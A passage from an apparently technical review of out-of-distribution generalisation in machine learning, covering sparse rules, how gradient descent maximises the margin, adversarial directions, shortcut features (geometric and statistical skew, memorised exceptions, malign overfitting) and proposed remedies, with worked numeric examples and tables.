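The differences in the share are small, and smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Over a longer training run, activity in the large model became more concentrated and then spread out again while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model's activity becomes broad for what it has learned well and stays narrower for unfamiliar inputs.

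Jin and colleagues' finding that activity was sparsest where accuracy was lowest would be evidence against the idea that sparse activity makes a network generalise, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. The theorems compare rules, whereas Jin and colleagues compare inputs to a single trained model. The features that the model's output can depend on are the same however many of its units are active on a given input.

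Suresh, Stanley and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state by adding up a few directions from a large collection. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with typing errors. When every word contained an error, the autoencoder needed nearly 30 per cent more directions than for clean text. They saw a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, on exam questions from many subjects. Errors in 5 per cent of the words lowered its accuracy on these questions from 66.7 to 51 per cent.

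The two findings are compatible because one concerns how concentrated activity is among the numbers in a hidden state, and the other concerns how many of the autoencoder's learned directions are needed to describe that state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The state (1, 1) is spread evenly over both numbers but needs only one direction, while (2, 0) is concentrated in one number but needs both directions, since it is their sum. An unfamiliar input can therefore make activity more concentrated and still require more learned directions to describe it. The studies also used different layers and kinds of unfamiliar input.

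Suresh and colleagues turn the effect into a score for detecting distribution shift. The score adds the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the hidden state, relative to its usual error, to a weighted sum of the strengths of the active directions. A direction that is active on 1 per cent of training inputs gets a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, while one that is active on half of them gets a weight of zero. The score also picked out successful *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Further training on texts with typing errors improved the small model more when the texts had high scores than when they had the lowest scores.

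A score like this could help a learner decide when to abstain, but it measures how unusual an input is, not whether the model's rule still works on that input. In the pixel example, a yellow pixel might raise the score for a network that had learned x and for one that had learned x XOR y, although only the first would still predict correctly.

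## How does maximising the margin shape behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

The theorems about sparsity show when a sparse rule carries over to new data, but not why a learner would choose one. By contrast, ordinary training tends to widen the margin even when the objective doesn't include it. If a wide margin also made a rule ignore irrelevant changes, it would help explain why trained networks cope with unfamiliar inputs.

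### The margin problem

Suppose the labels y are 1 and −1, and a linear rule labels an input x by the sign of the score w · x. The distance of a training example from the decision boundary is y(w · x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The *margin* γ is the smallest of these distances. Doubling w doubles the scores and the length, so it changes neither the rule nor the margin. We can therefore fix the scale by requiring the smallest value of y(w · x) to be 1, which makes the margin 1/‖w‖. Finding the widest margin then becomes the *support vector problem*:

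minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w · x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The examples for which y(w · x) is exactly 1 are the *support vectors*. They alone determine the solution.

In ordinary learning theory, bounds can depend on the margin instead of the number of features. Suppose that s inputs all lie within a distance R of the origin and that, however we label them, some linear rule separates them with a margin of at least γ. Then s is at most R²/γ². For any labelling, some weight vector of length 1 achieves the margin, and each yx has a component of at least γ along it, so the sum of all the yx has length at least sγ. But if we choose the labels by tossing coins, the average squared length of this sum is at most sR². Hence s²γ² ≤ sR². With R = 10 and γ = 1, the limit is 100 inputs, however many features there are. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard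 margin bounds imply that linear rules with a large margin generalise well. These bounds again assume that D′ equals D.

The margin also guarantees that, under any test distribution, the rule correctly classifies every input that lies less than γ from a training example with the same correct label. This covers changes smaller than γ in any direction. The effect of a larger change depends on whether it moves the input towards the boundary or along it.

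### Why training widens the margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some linear rule fits all the training data, gradient descent on the usual classification loss finds the maximum-margin rule, even without an explicit margin objective. This loss, the *logistic loss*, is log(1 + e^−u) for each example, where u = y(w · x). It gets smaller as u grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights after the rule has classified everything correctly.

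Each example pulls w in the direction yx with a strength of about e^−u. If two examples have u = 5 and u = 10, the nearer one pulls about 150 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the values are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and w approaches a sum of their yx with positive coefficients. This is the condition that identifies the solution of the support vector problem.

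After t steps, the weights are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. This holds for any starting point and any small enough step size. The direction of w typically approaches that of ŵ at a rate of 1/log t, so halving the gap can require going from a thousand steps to a million. Meanwhile, the loss falls about a thousandfold. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a model whose training error is already zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the result to gradient descent's tendency to find small weights in linear regression.

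Lyu and Li (2019) extended the result to deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is *homogeneous* of order L if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Because larger weights can raise the output, Lyu and Li define the *normalised margin* as the smallest value of y times the output, divided by ‖w‖^L, where w now contains all the weights. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the corresponding margin problem, where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement.

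A stationary point need not have the widest possible margin, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent fails to reach the widest margin. Their proof for ReLU networks also assumes infinitely small steps. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the normalised margin kept growing for 10,000 passes through the data, with or without bias terms. It grew much faster when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The distance an image had to move to cross the decision boundary also increased noticeably, for both training and test images.

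There are similar results for other models and optimisers. Aaronson and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tarzanagh and colleagues that the attention mechanism of transformers is biased towards a maximum-margin solution. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) cites several papers on other optimisers, including a 2025 comparison of gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

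### A feature that never varied

In the pixel example, the maximum-margin rule can ignore the pixel even though the training data never show that it is irrelevant. Since y is now the label, let a be the animal (1 for a dog, −1 for a cat) and p the pixel's colour, with p = 1 for red. The training inputs (a, p) are (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, 1) with label −1. For weights (w₁, w₂), the support vector problem requires

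w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0). The pixel gets no weight, so the rule stays correct whatever colour the pixel takes later.

Gradient descent reaches this solution even if w₂, the weight on the pixel, starts positive. The cat is then nearer the boundary than the dog, so it contributes more to the gradient, and w₂ decreases. If w₂ starts negative, the dog is nearer and contributes more, so w₂ increases.

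However, this depends on the symmetry between the two examples. Soudry and colleagues point out that a feature fixed at 1 acts as an intercept, which shifts the boundary, and that a wider margin may require this shift. Suppose the dog's score on the first feature is 4 instead of 1, so that the training inputs are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The solution is now (0.5, −0.5), and its weight on the pixel moves the boundary towards the dog. If p falls below −1, this rule misclassifies the cat as a dog.

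Subtracting each feature's training average from its values solves the problem here. The pixel becomes 0 in both examples, the first feature becomes 2.5 and −2.5, and the solution is (0.4, 0).

The maximum-margin solution ignores features that are always 0 in training, because it is a combination of training inputs and so lies in the space P that they span. More generally, moving an input in any direction perpendicular to P does not change its score. If the ground truth also depends only on the part of the input in P, the theorem on subspace juntas applies, and D′ may differ from D in any way perpendicular to P. The learner doesn't need to identify these directions.

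However, the two-feature example leaves out the harder competing rule, XOR. This rule is the product ap here, so a linear class excludes it regardless of the margin. Adding a third feature, s · ap, where s > 0 sets its scale, allows a linear model to represent the rule. The maximum-margin weights are then (1, 0, s)/(1 + s²).

| Scale s of the product | Maximum-margin weights | Score when the pixel is yellow (p = −1) |
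|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0, 0.099) | 0.98a: correct |
| 1 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0: undecided |
| 2 | (0.2, 0, 0.4) | −0.6a: always wrong |

Maximising the margin favours the feature with the larger scale, because that feature needs less weight to reach a score of 1. It therefore solves Goodman's riddle only if the learner already represents the correct rule at a larger scale than the XOR rule. If both rules have the same scale, they get equal weight.

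### Where margin and sparsity meet

The margin also depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Gradient descent uses their ordinary length, or *L2 norm*. According to Soudry and colleagues, adjusting one weight at a time in small enough steps leads to the maximum margin under the *L1 norm*, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one by one, works in essentially this way. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) cites a result that Adam favours the margin under the *L∞ norm*, which is the largest absolute value among the weights.

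Suppose the training inputs are (2, 1) with label 1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Maximising the margin under each norm gives a different rule. The last column shows each rule's score for a new input, (2, −5), whose correct label is 1 because the label depends only on the first feature.

| Norm | Learner that favours it | Weights | Score for (2, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | AdaBoost | (0.5, 0) | 1: correct |
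| L2 | gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.2: wrong |
| L∞ | Adam | (0.33, 0.33) | −1: wrong |

The L1 solution puts all its weight on the feature that separates the classes most cheaply. In general, some L1 solution uses at most as many features as there are training examples. The L2 solution shares the weight among all the features that help, so it is exposed to a change in any of them. (If only the second feature mattered, the L1 rule would be the worst of the three, since it ignores that feature.)

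With the L1 margin, the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, as it does for sparse rules. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, the same coin-tossing argument gives a limit on s of 2 ln(2n)/γ². Suppose there are 1,000 features, each 1 or −1, and the label is the majority vote of three of them. The L1 margin is 1/3, so the limit is about 137. For the L2 margin, R² is 1,000 and γ² is 1/3, so the limit is 3,000. With a million features, the L1 limit rises to about 261 and the L2 limit to 3 million.

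Aaronson and colleagues used an L1 penalty in the census experiment. Soudry and colleagues cite a proof that shrinking such a penalty towards zero leads to the maximum L1 margin. That proof doesn't apply to the census data, because no rule in the experiment fitted them perfectly. Even with the weakest penalty, balanced accuracy on the training data was only 88 per cent.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) showed that wide two-layer networks maximise something close to an L1 margin even when they train by ordinary gradient descent. A neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. If these have sizes b and c, then for a fixed contribution q = bc, the sum b² + c² is smallest when b = c, where it equals 2q. A penalty on the squares of the weights therefore becomes a penalty on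 the sum of the contributions, which is an L1 norm over neurons instead of features. If only the outgoing weights can change, the penalty grows with the square of each contribution, and training finds an L2 solution instead.

Because its neurons can turn during training, the network can adapt to subspace juntas, where the label depends on only a few directions in the input. Suppose the label depends on three directions among 1,000. The network can use neurons that point only in those three, with weights no larger than it would need if the other 997 did not exist. The maximum margin is therefore at least as large as in the three-dimensional problem, and Chizat and Bach derive bounds that don't depend on the total number of features. A network with fixed random neurons lacks this advantage because it cannot turn them towards the relevant directions.

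The theorem describes infinitely wide networks whose initial neurons cover every direction. It assumes that training settles on a limit, which Chizat and Bach do not prove, and does not establish how long this takes. The main proof also requires a smoother activation than ReLU, though in their experiments ReLU networks did benefit from training both layers. The bounds apply to new inputs from D. A network that can reach a wide margin with three directions may still use others that help separate the training examples.

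### Weights that training leaves behind

In theory, a deep network should also ignore directions that never occur in training. At a stationary point of Lyu and Li's margin problem, the incoming weights of each first-layer neuron are a combination of training inputs, just as in the linear case. But this describes the limit of infinitely long training. Real networks start with random weights in every direction, and the gradient of the loss has no component in directions absent from the training data, so the weights in those directions keep their initial values while the others grow. After t steps, the growth is roughly proportional to the cube root of log t in a three-layer network, so going from a thousand steps to a million adds only about 26 per cent.

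Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences. They study a network with n input features whose training data leave ℓ directions unused, and they train only the first layer. With standard initial weights, a small change of the input in the most sensitive unused direction changes the output at a rate of at least

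√(αℓ/(2n)),

where α is the fraction of neurons active on that input. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

They report that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR10 pictures. If we treat the other 2,856 of the 3,072 as unused and assume that half the neurons are active, the rate is at least 0.48. A shift of about 2 units could then change the output by 1, while a picture with values all around 1 has a length of about 55. This comparison is rough because the unused directions in real pictures vary slightly and the rate can change along the way.

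Melamed and colleagues prove that such shifts change the label by constructing a single direction that works for every input in the data's subspace, although the distance needed varies with the input. The theorem requires many more unused directions than neurons. With 100,000 features and 100 neurons, for example, it needs about 66,000 unused directions. Melamed and colleagues attribute this requirement to their method of proof.

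These are worst-case directions, and most distribution shifts do not align with them so closely. If a single pixel was always 0 in training, changing it to 1 typically changes the same network's output by only about 0.013. A shift in a random unused direction has a similar effect per unit, so it would need a length of about 78 to change the output by 1. This may be why people don't expect one yellow pixel to fool a practical network. Training never removed the leftover weights, but they are small and mostly cancel out.

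Melamed and colleagues suggest two remedies: smaller initial weights and weight decay. Reducing the initial weights' standard deviation from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) lowers the rate to at most 1/√n, or 0.018 for CIFAR10. Weight decay also helped networks discard irrelevant directions in Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' analysis. If each step removes 0.01 per cent of each weight, about 44,000 steps shrink the weights by the same factor.

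In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer increased how far inputs had to move in directions the data didn't use before the predicted label changed. They had almost no effect on this distance within the data's own subspace. Both distances were measured on 200 inputs.

Fully maximising the margin does not always make a network robust. Melamed and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Vardi and colleagues for training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In any two-layer ReLU network that training on such inputs might converge to, a small change to each training input can flip its predicted label. The normalised margin measures the output relative to the size of the weights. In fully connected ReLU networks, it gives a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary, but that bound may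 be very small.

### Transfer bounds that use the margin

In 2019, Yuchen Zhang and colleagues brought the margin into domain adaptation theory with the *margin disparity discrepancy*. It compares the learned rule h with critics from the same class, as Rosenfeld and Garg later did. A critic fully disagrees with h on an input if it gives a different label, and partly disagrees if it gives the same label with a score below a chosen threshold. The discrepancy is the largest amount by which any critic's average disagreement with h on D′ exceeds its average on D. The test error of h is at most its training error plus this discrepancy plus λ, where the training error and λ also count correct answers with low scores as partly wrong.

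Using the margin can make the bound useful in the pixel example. Suppose the three features are a, p and 0.1 · ap, weight vectors have length at most 1, the threshold is 1, and h is the correct rule, a. If we count only differences in labels, the XOR critic again makes the discrepancy 100 per cent. With the margin, the XOR critic's score on red photographs is only 0.1, which counts as 90 per cent disagreement. On yellow photographs the disagreement is 100 per cent, an increase of only 10 percentage points. The worst critic in the class, which combines a with the product ap, produces an increase of about 20 percentage points. The other two terms are zero, so the bound guarantees at most 20 per cent error on D′.

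The guarantee holds because the product feature has a small scale. If the product had the same scale as a, the XOR critic could also reach the threshold, and the bound would return to 100 per cent.

*Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin to give a guarantee for each input. The method adds random noise to a network's internal representation of the input and averages the predictions. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the average confidence in a label is q, no shift of the representation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(q) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.64 for 90 per cent confidence and 1.16 for 99 per cent. To increase the limit, the network is trained with a method meant to widen the margin, which in practice concentrates on the examples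 with the highest loss for part of the training.

The guarantee holds for any network, but it ensures only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. It also doesn't limit how far a change such as a new hospital's scanner moves the representation. Two networks could have equally wide margins around their training photographs, yet a yellow pixel could move the representation by 0.1 in one and by 10 in the other.

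Aaronson and colleagues do not use the margin in their theorems, and they leave its role in OOD generalisation open. For linear rules, maximising the margin is enough to make h ignore directions absent from the training data, which is part of what the theorems need. But h may still rely on a feature that varied in training and happened to follow the label.

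## When does the margin favour the wrong feature?

Suppose a core feature and a shortcut feature both match the label in every training example, but the shortcut is three times as large. The training inputs are (1, 3) with label 1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. Both give the constraint w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies it is (0.1, 0.3). If the shortcut reverses in the test data, an input with label 1 becomes (1, −3). Its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the maximum-margin rule misclassifies it and, by symmetry, all the other test inputs.

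Sparsity doesn't help here. Maximising the L1 margin gives (0, 1/3), which uses only the shortcut, and the score after the reversal is −1. The correct rule, (1, 0), is just as sparse but has three times the L1 norm. Maximising the L∞ margin gives (0.25, 0.25) and a score of −0.5. For a core feature of size c and a shortcut of size s, maximising the margin under any of the three norms gives the right answer after a reversal if c is larger than s, and the wrong one if c is smaller.

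The example therefore counts against both sparsity and maximum margin as explanations, since a rule can have the widest margin, use the fewest features and still be wrong on every test input. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem on sparse rules gives no guarantee here, as in the earlier example of fever and cough.

Now add one training example that contradicts the shortcut, (1, −3) with label 1. This gives a second constraint, w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two constraints gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the solution is (1, 0) and the shortcut gets no weight. One exception among a million examples is enough, because the maximum margin depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are.

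This makes the behaviour of real classifiers puzzling. Photographs of cows mostly show grass and photographs of camels mostly show sand, and classifiers often rely on the background even though there are exceptions. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the cause in deliberately easy tasks, where the core features determine the label perfectly, their distribution never changes, and the shortcut takes only two values in training. They found two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

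### Exceptions that are easy to fit

Suppose the exception is (5, −3) instead of (1, −3), like a cow on sand whose shape is unusually clear. The constraints are now w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and 5w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is (1/3, 2/9). This rule gives weight to the shortcut but still fits all the training data, because the exception's core value is large enough to outweigh its shortcut value. But a cow on sand with an ordinary core value of 1 scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the rule misclassifies it.

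Exceptions can be easier to fit as a group because there are few of them, even if each one is typical. Nagarajan and colleagues computed 50,000 random features from images of handwritten digits and found the maximum-margin rule for samples of different sizes. The rule's weight vector was longer for larger samples. They suspect, but don't prove, that this is because larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult images.

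Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on the core features alone that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Let w_min be the shortest one that gives the exceptions a score of at least 1 and still classifies the other examples correctly. *Geometric skew* is the gap between the lengths of these two vectors.

Suppose the shortcut is always 1 or −1, w_all has length 20 and w_min has length 2. A rule that ignores the shortcut needs a length of 20, but a rule that uses it can be much shorter. A weight of 1 on the shortcut gives every ordinary example a score of 1 and every exception a score of −1, and adding 2w_min to the core weights raises the exceptions to 1. The total length is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, so the maximum-margin solution can't be longer than that. If its weight on the shortcut is u, the core features must contribute at least 1 − u to every score, which takes a length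 of at least 20(1 − u). So 20(1 − u) ≤ 4.1, which means u is at least 0.79. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an ordinary example's score by 2u, or at least 1.58, enough to misclassify any example with a score near 1.

A similar argument gives an upper bound on u. The shortcut lowers the exceptions' scores by u, so the core weights must give them scores of at least 1 + u. In the example, the core weights then have length at least 2(1 + u), and the whole solution is never longer than w_all. If the two lengths were 19 and 20 instead of 2 and 20, u could be at most about 0.05. In these easy tasks, the maximum-margin rule therefore gives the shortcut almost no weight when there is little geometric skew.

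Nagarajan and colleagues also tested this on survey data about obesity. A maximum-margin rule trained on the original data classified every test case correctly and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. The researchers then selected a training set in which this feature matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for ten. A rule trained on this set was 99.5 per cent accurate on test cases where the feature matched the label, but only 57.2 per cent on the rest.

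In another experiment, they trained a deep network on 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, of which 99.9 per cent were bluish and 0.1 per cent greenish. The colour was unrelated to the animal, yet accuracy on greenish photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower. They attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels, which also shows the animal. Blue minus green is 0.9 times the original picture in a bluish photograph and −0.9 times the picture in a greenish one. A rule that uses this difference to classify bluish photographs correctly therefore gives the opposite answer on greenish ones.

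This is the rule x XOR y from the pixel example, with the colour of the whole photograph in place of one pixel. The margin favours it because the difference in colour is nearly as large as the picture itself. About 18 greenish photographs contradicted the rule in training, too few to remove it. The failure shrank when 10 per cent of the photographs were greenish.

### Training that stops too soon

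Even when the maximum-margin rule ignores the shortcut, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach that rule. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are both 1 or −1, and the shortcut matches the label in a fraction p of the training examples. At the start, all examples contribute equally to the gradient, so the shortcut's weight grows 2p − 1 times as fast as the core feature's, or 0.8 times as fast if p is 0.9. The examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label have lower scores, so they soon contribute more to the gradient and stop the shortcut's weight from growing. But by then the gradients are small, and the core feature's weight grows only logarithmically.

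Nagarajan and colleagues call this *statistical skew*. For infinitely small steps and the loss e^(−yh), where h is the score, they solve the example exactly. After training time t, the weights satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The table gives the shortcut's weight as a share of the core feature's weight, w₂/w₁.

| Shortcut matches the label in | t = 1 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
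|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of examples | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99% of examples | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

All these ratios are below 1, so the rule still predicts correctly when the shortcut reverses but stays the same size. It fails if the reversed shortcut also grows enough. With p = 0.99 and t = 1,000, a reversed shortcut 2.4 times its training size outweighs the core feature.

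To separate this effect from geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that didn't. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum margin unchanged, but neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10 pictures. On CIFAR10, even the network trained on the balanced set was somewhat sensitive to the shortcut, so the two skews don't fully explain why networks rely on it.

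### Memorising the exceptions

A model with many features can also fit an exception without learning anything from it about the shortcut. If we add a third feature to the opening example, equal to 3 for the exception and 0 for all other examples, the exception becomes (1, −3, 3) and the maximum-margin solution is (5/14, 3/14, 3/7). The third weight corrects the score of the exception only. A new input (1, −3, 0) lacks the third feature, so its score is 5/14 − 9/14 = −2/7, which has the wrong sign.

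In high dimension, almost every example has something like a third feature of its own, because the random parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this affects larger models. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA photographs, where few of the blond people are men. The other, Waterbirds, was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most birds of each kind appear against a matching background. They divided the data into four groups by label and shortcut, and gave small groups extra weight so that every group counted equally in training. The table shows the highest test error among the four groups.

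| Data | Best small model | Large models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error, by contrast, was lower for large models. Small models couldn't fit all the training data, so they couldn't memorise the exceptions and had to use features that worked for every group. In the simulation, increasing model size was no longer harmful when the shortcut features carried no information, the groups were equally large, or the shortcut was noisy enough compared with the core features.

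Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples each rule must memorise. In their linear model, the core feature is the label plus bell-shaped noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16 per cent of examples. Suppose there are 200,100 training examples, 100 of them exceptions to a nearly noiseless shortcut. A rule that uses only the core feature must memorise at least about 32,000 examples, while a rule that uses the shortcut must memorise only 100. Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared length of the weights, so the maximum margin favours the shortcut.

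They prove that, with exceptions this rare and enough noise features, the maximum-margin rule probably has an error of at least two thirds on some group. Without noise features to memorise with, the reweighted rule's worst-group error is below one quarter when data are plentiful. Reweighting has no effect on the large model because the maximum margin doesn't depend on how the examples are weighted. The theorem needs a noisy core feature, which Nagarajan and colleagues excluded from their easy tasks.

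### When fitting all the data is the problem

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some problems, every learner that fits all the training data with a positive margin fails. In these problems, switching to another rule that fits the data with a different kind of margin can't help.

Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label y is

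x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise,

where the core direction μ_c and the shortcut direction μ_s are perpendicular and unknown. The number θ is 1 in the first environment and has another value, such as 0, in the second. In a new environment it may be anything from −1 to 1, and the *robust error* is the highest error over that range. The learner knows which environment each training example came from.

For any margin chosen in advance up to a certain limit, however small, and any target error, Wald and colleagues show that there are problems of this kind for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99 per cent:

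- A two-stage method finds a rule whose robust error is below the target.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, fits all the training data with a margin above the chosen one.
- Whatever the learner, if its rule fits all the training data with the chosen margin, the robust error is at least 50 per cent.

If the target error is small enough, the rule that uses only μ_c also fits all the training data. But no learner can reliably distinguish it from the other rules that fit.

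To see why, we can write the weights as a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and a coefficient β, plus a remainder. The remainder has almost no effect because, in a very high dimension, it is nearly perpendicular to both unknown directions. The noise in each example is also nearly perpendicular to the noise in the others, so fitting an example essentially requires its β to be positive.

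Suppose 800 examples have θ = 1 and 100 have θ = 0, all with the same β, and μ_s is twice as long as μ_c. All 900 examples contribute to the core signal, so its strength is 900 in suitable units. Only the first 800 contribute to the shortcut signal, but each contributes four times as much, so its strength is 3,200. If θ is −1 in a new environment, the total signal is 900 − 3,200, which is negative, so the rule is wrong more often than right. Setting β to zero for the first 800 examples would remove the shortcut, but the rule would then fail to fit many of them.

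The learner could instead give those 800 examples very small positive coefficients. This makes the margin small, and the theorem then guarantees failure only if the shortcut is stronger. If the margin is 0.001 times the typical length of an input, a rough calculation that ignores constants suggests μ_s would have to be about 3.7 times as long as μ_c. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fitting the data is harmful in every problem. The proof also depends on μ_c and μ_s pointing in random directions, so it doesn't cover a learner that is given information about them, for example that the core direction involves only a few features.

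In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, Wald and colleagues tested IRM and several other methods designed to ignore shortcuts. These methods helped when there were few features, but as the number of features grew, the methods began to fit all the training data and their robust accuracy fell to about that of ordinary training. The two-stage method continued to learn robust rules.

### What the remedies need to know

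Most remedies with a clear theoretical basis require labels that show which examples contradict the shortcut, or at least which environment each came from.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Labels the learner needs besides the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | slow convergence | none |
| Repeating the exceptions | slow convergence | which examples are exceptions |
| Scaling down the exceptions' margins | exceptions that are easier to fit | which examples are exceptions |
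| Removing ordinary examples until the groups are equal | cheap memorisation of exceptions | the group of each example |
| Two-stage training | reliance on the shortcut caused by fitting all the data | the environment of each example |

Nagarajan and colleagues proposed the first three. In the example with the exception (5, −3), dividing the exception's score by five before maximising the smallest score restores the solution (1, 0). The right factor depends on how much easier the exceptions are, which the learner must estimate or find by trial.

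Sagawa and colleagues reduced the error on the worst group in CelebA by removing data. A large network trained on only 3.4 per cent of the training examples had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best model trained on all the data, a small one with reweighting. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent.

Wald and colleagues' two-stage method trains a separate classifier for each environment on part of the data, then combines their scores using two coefficients. It chooses these coefficients on the remaining data so that examples with label 1 get the same average score in both environments. In the example with θ = 1 and θ = 0, the method ignores the first classifier and uses the second. On Waterbirds, a penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently stopped working in ordinary training once the model had about 1,000 features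 and fitted all the data. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference in missed positives by about 20 per cent on average, regardless of the number of features.

None of these remedies helps in the opening example, where the training data contain no exceptions.

In 2023, Puli and colleagues proposed aiming for uniform margins, meaning similar scores for all examples, instead of maximising the smallest margin. Their approach needs no labels for the shortcut. Suppose the memorisation example also contains an ordinary input (1, 3, 3). The maximum-margin solution stays the same and gives this input a score of 16/7, compared with 1 for the others. If all the scores must be equal, the second and third weights must be zero, which leaves only the core feature.

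Without the extra input, however, the maximum-margin scores were already equal, and the rule was still wrong. When there are more features than examples, a model can usually equalise all the scores by memorising the examples, whatever weight it gives the shortcut. Requiring uniform margins also assumes that the core feature has a similar size in every example. With the exception (5, −3), requiring equal scores gives (1/3, 2/9) again. Wald and colleagues' theorem also applies to a rule that fits all the data with uniform margins.

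Changing the optimiser needs no labels either. In 2025, Vasudeva and colleagues argued that Adam is less likely than stochastic gradient descent to learn a simple, nearly linear boundary in two-layer ReLU networks. Adam may therefore help when the shortcut is linear and the core feature is not. It doesn't help when both are linear and the shortcut is larger, since maximising the L∞ margin, as Adam tends to do in linear models, also failed in the opening example.

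Regularisation, such as weight decay, can even increase reliance on a shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one. For example, they replace a boat with a truck but keep the blue background. They then compute the covariance C between the model's output on the altered input and the original label.

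Suppose the label equals the core feature, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both have variance 1, and data are unlimited.

| λ | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the shortcut | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one, so it moves weight to the shortcut. C eventually falls because all the weights shrink, but the shortcut's share of the weight keeps rising. A classifier that used only the sign of the output would therefore rely more and more on the shortcut.

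With noisy labels and limited data, some regularisation reduces the error on D. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, if the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples per feature, the λ that minimises error on D lies in the range where C is still rising. Choosing λ by validation on D can therefore select a model that relies more on the shortcut. This is compatible with the case for weight decay in classification, where it speeds up convergence to a maximum-margin rule that, without geometric skew, ignores the shortcut.

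They also prove that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like a linear model with extra regularisation, even when λ is zero. With 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the tanh activation adds the equivalent of about 0.05 to λ, and the network relies noticeably on the shortcut. A more nearly linear activation adds only about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappears. Training such a network requires no information about the shortcut, but to measure C, someone has to specify which part of the input is the boat and which is the background.

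## Do networks pick the simplest rule that fits, and is it the right one?

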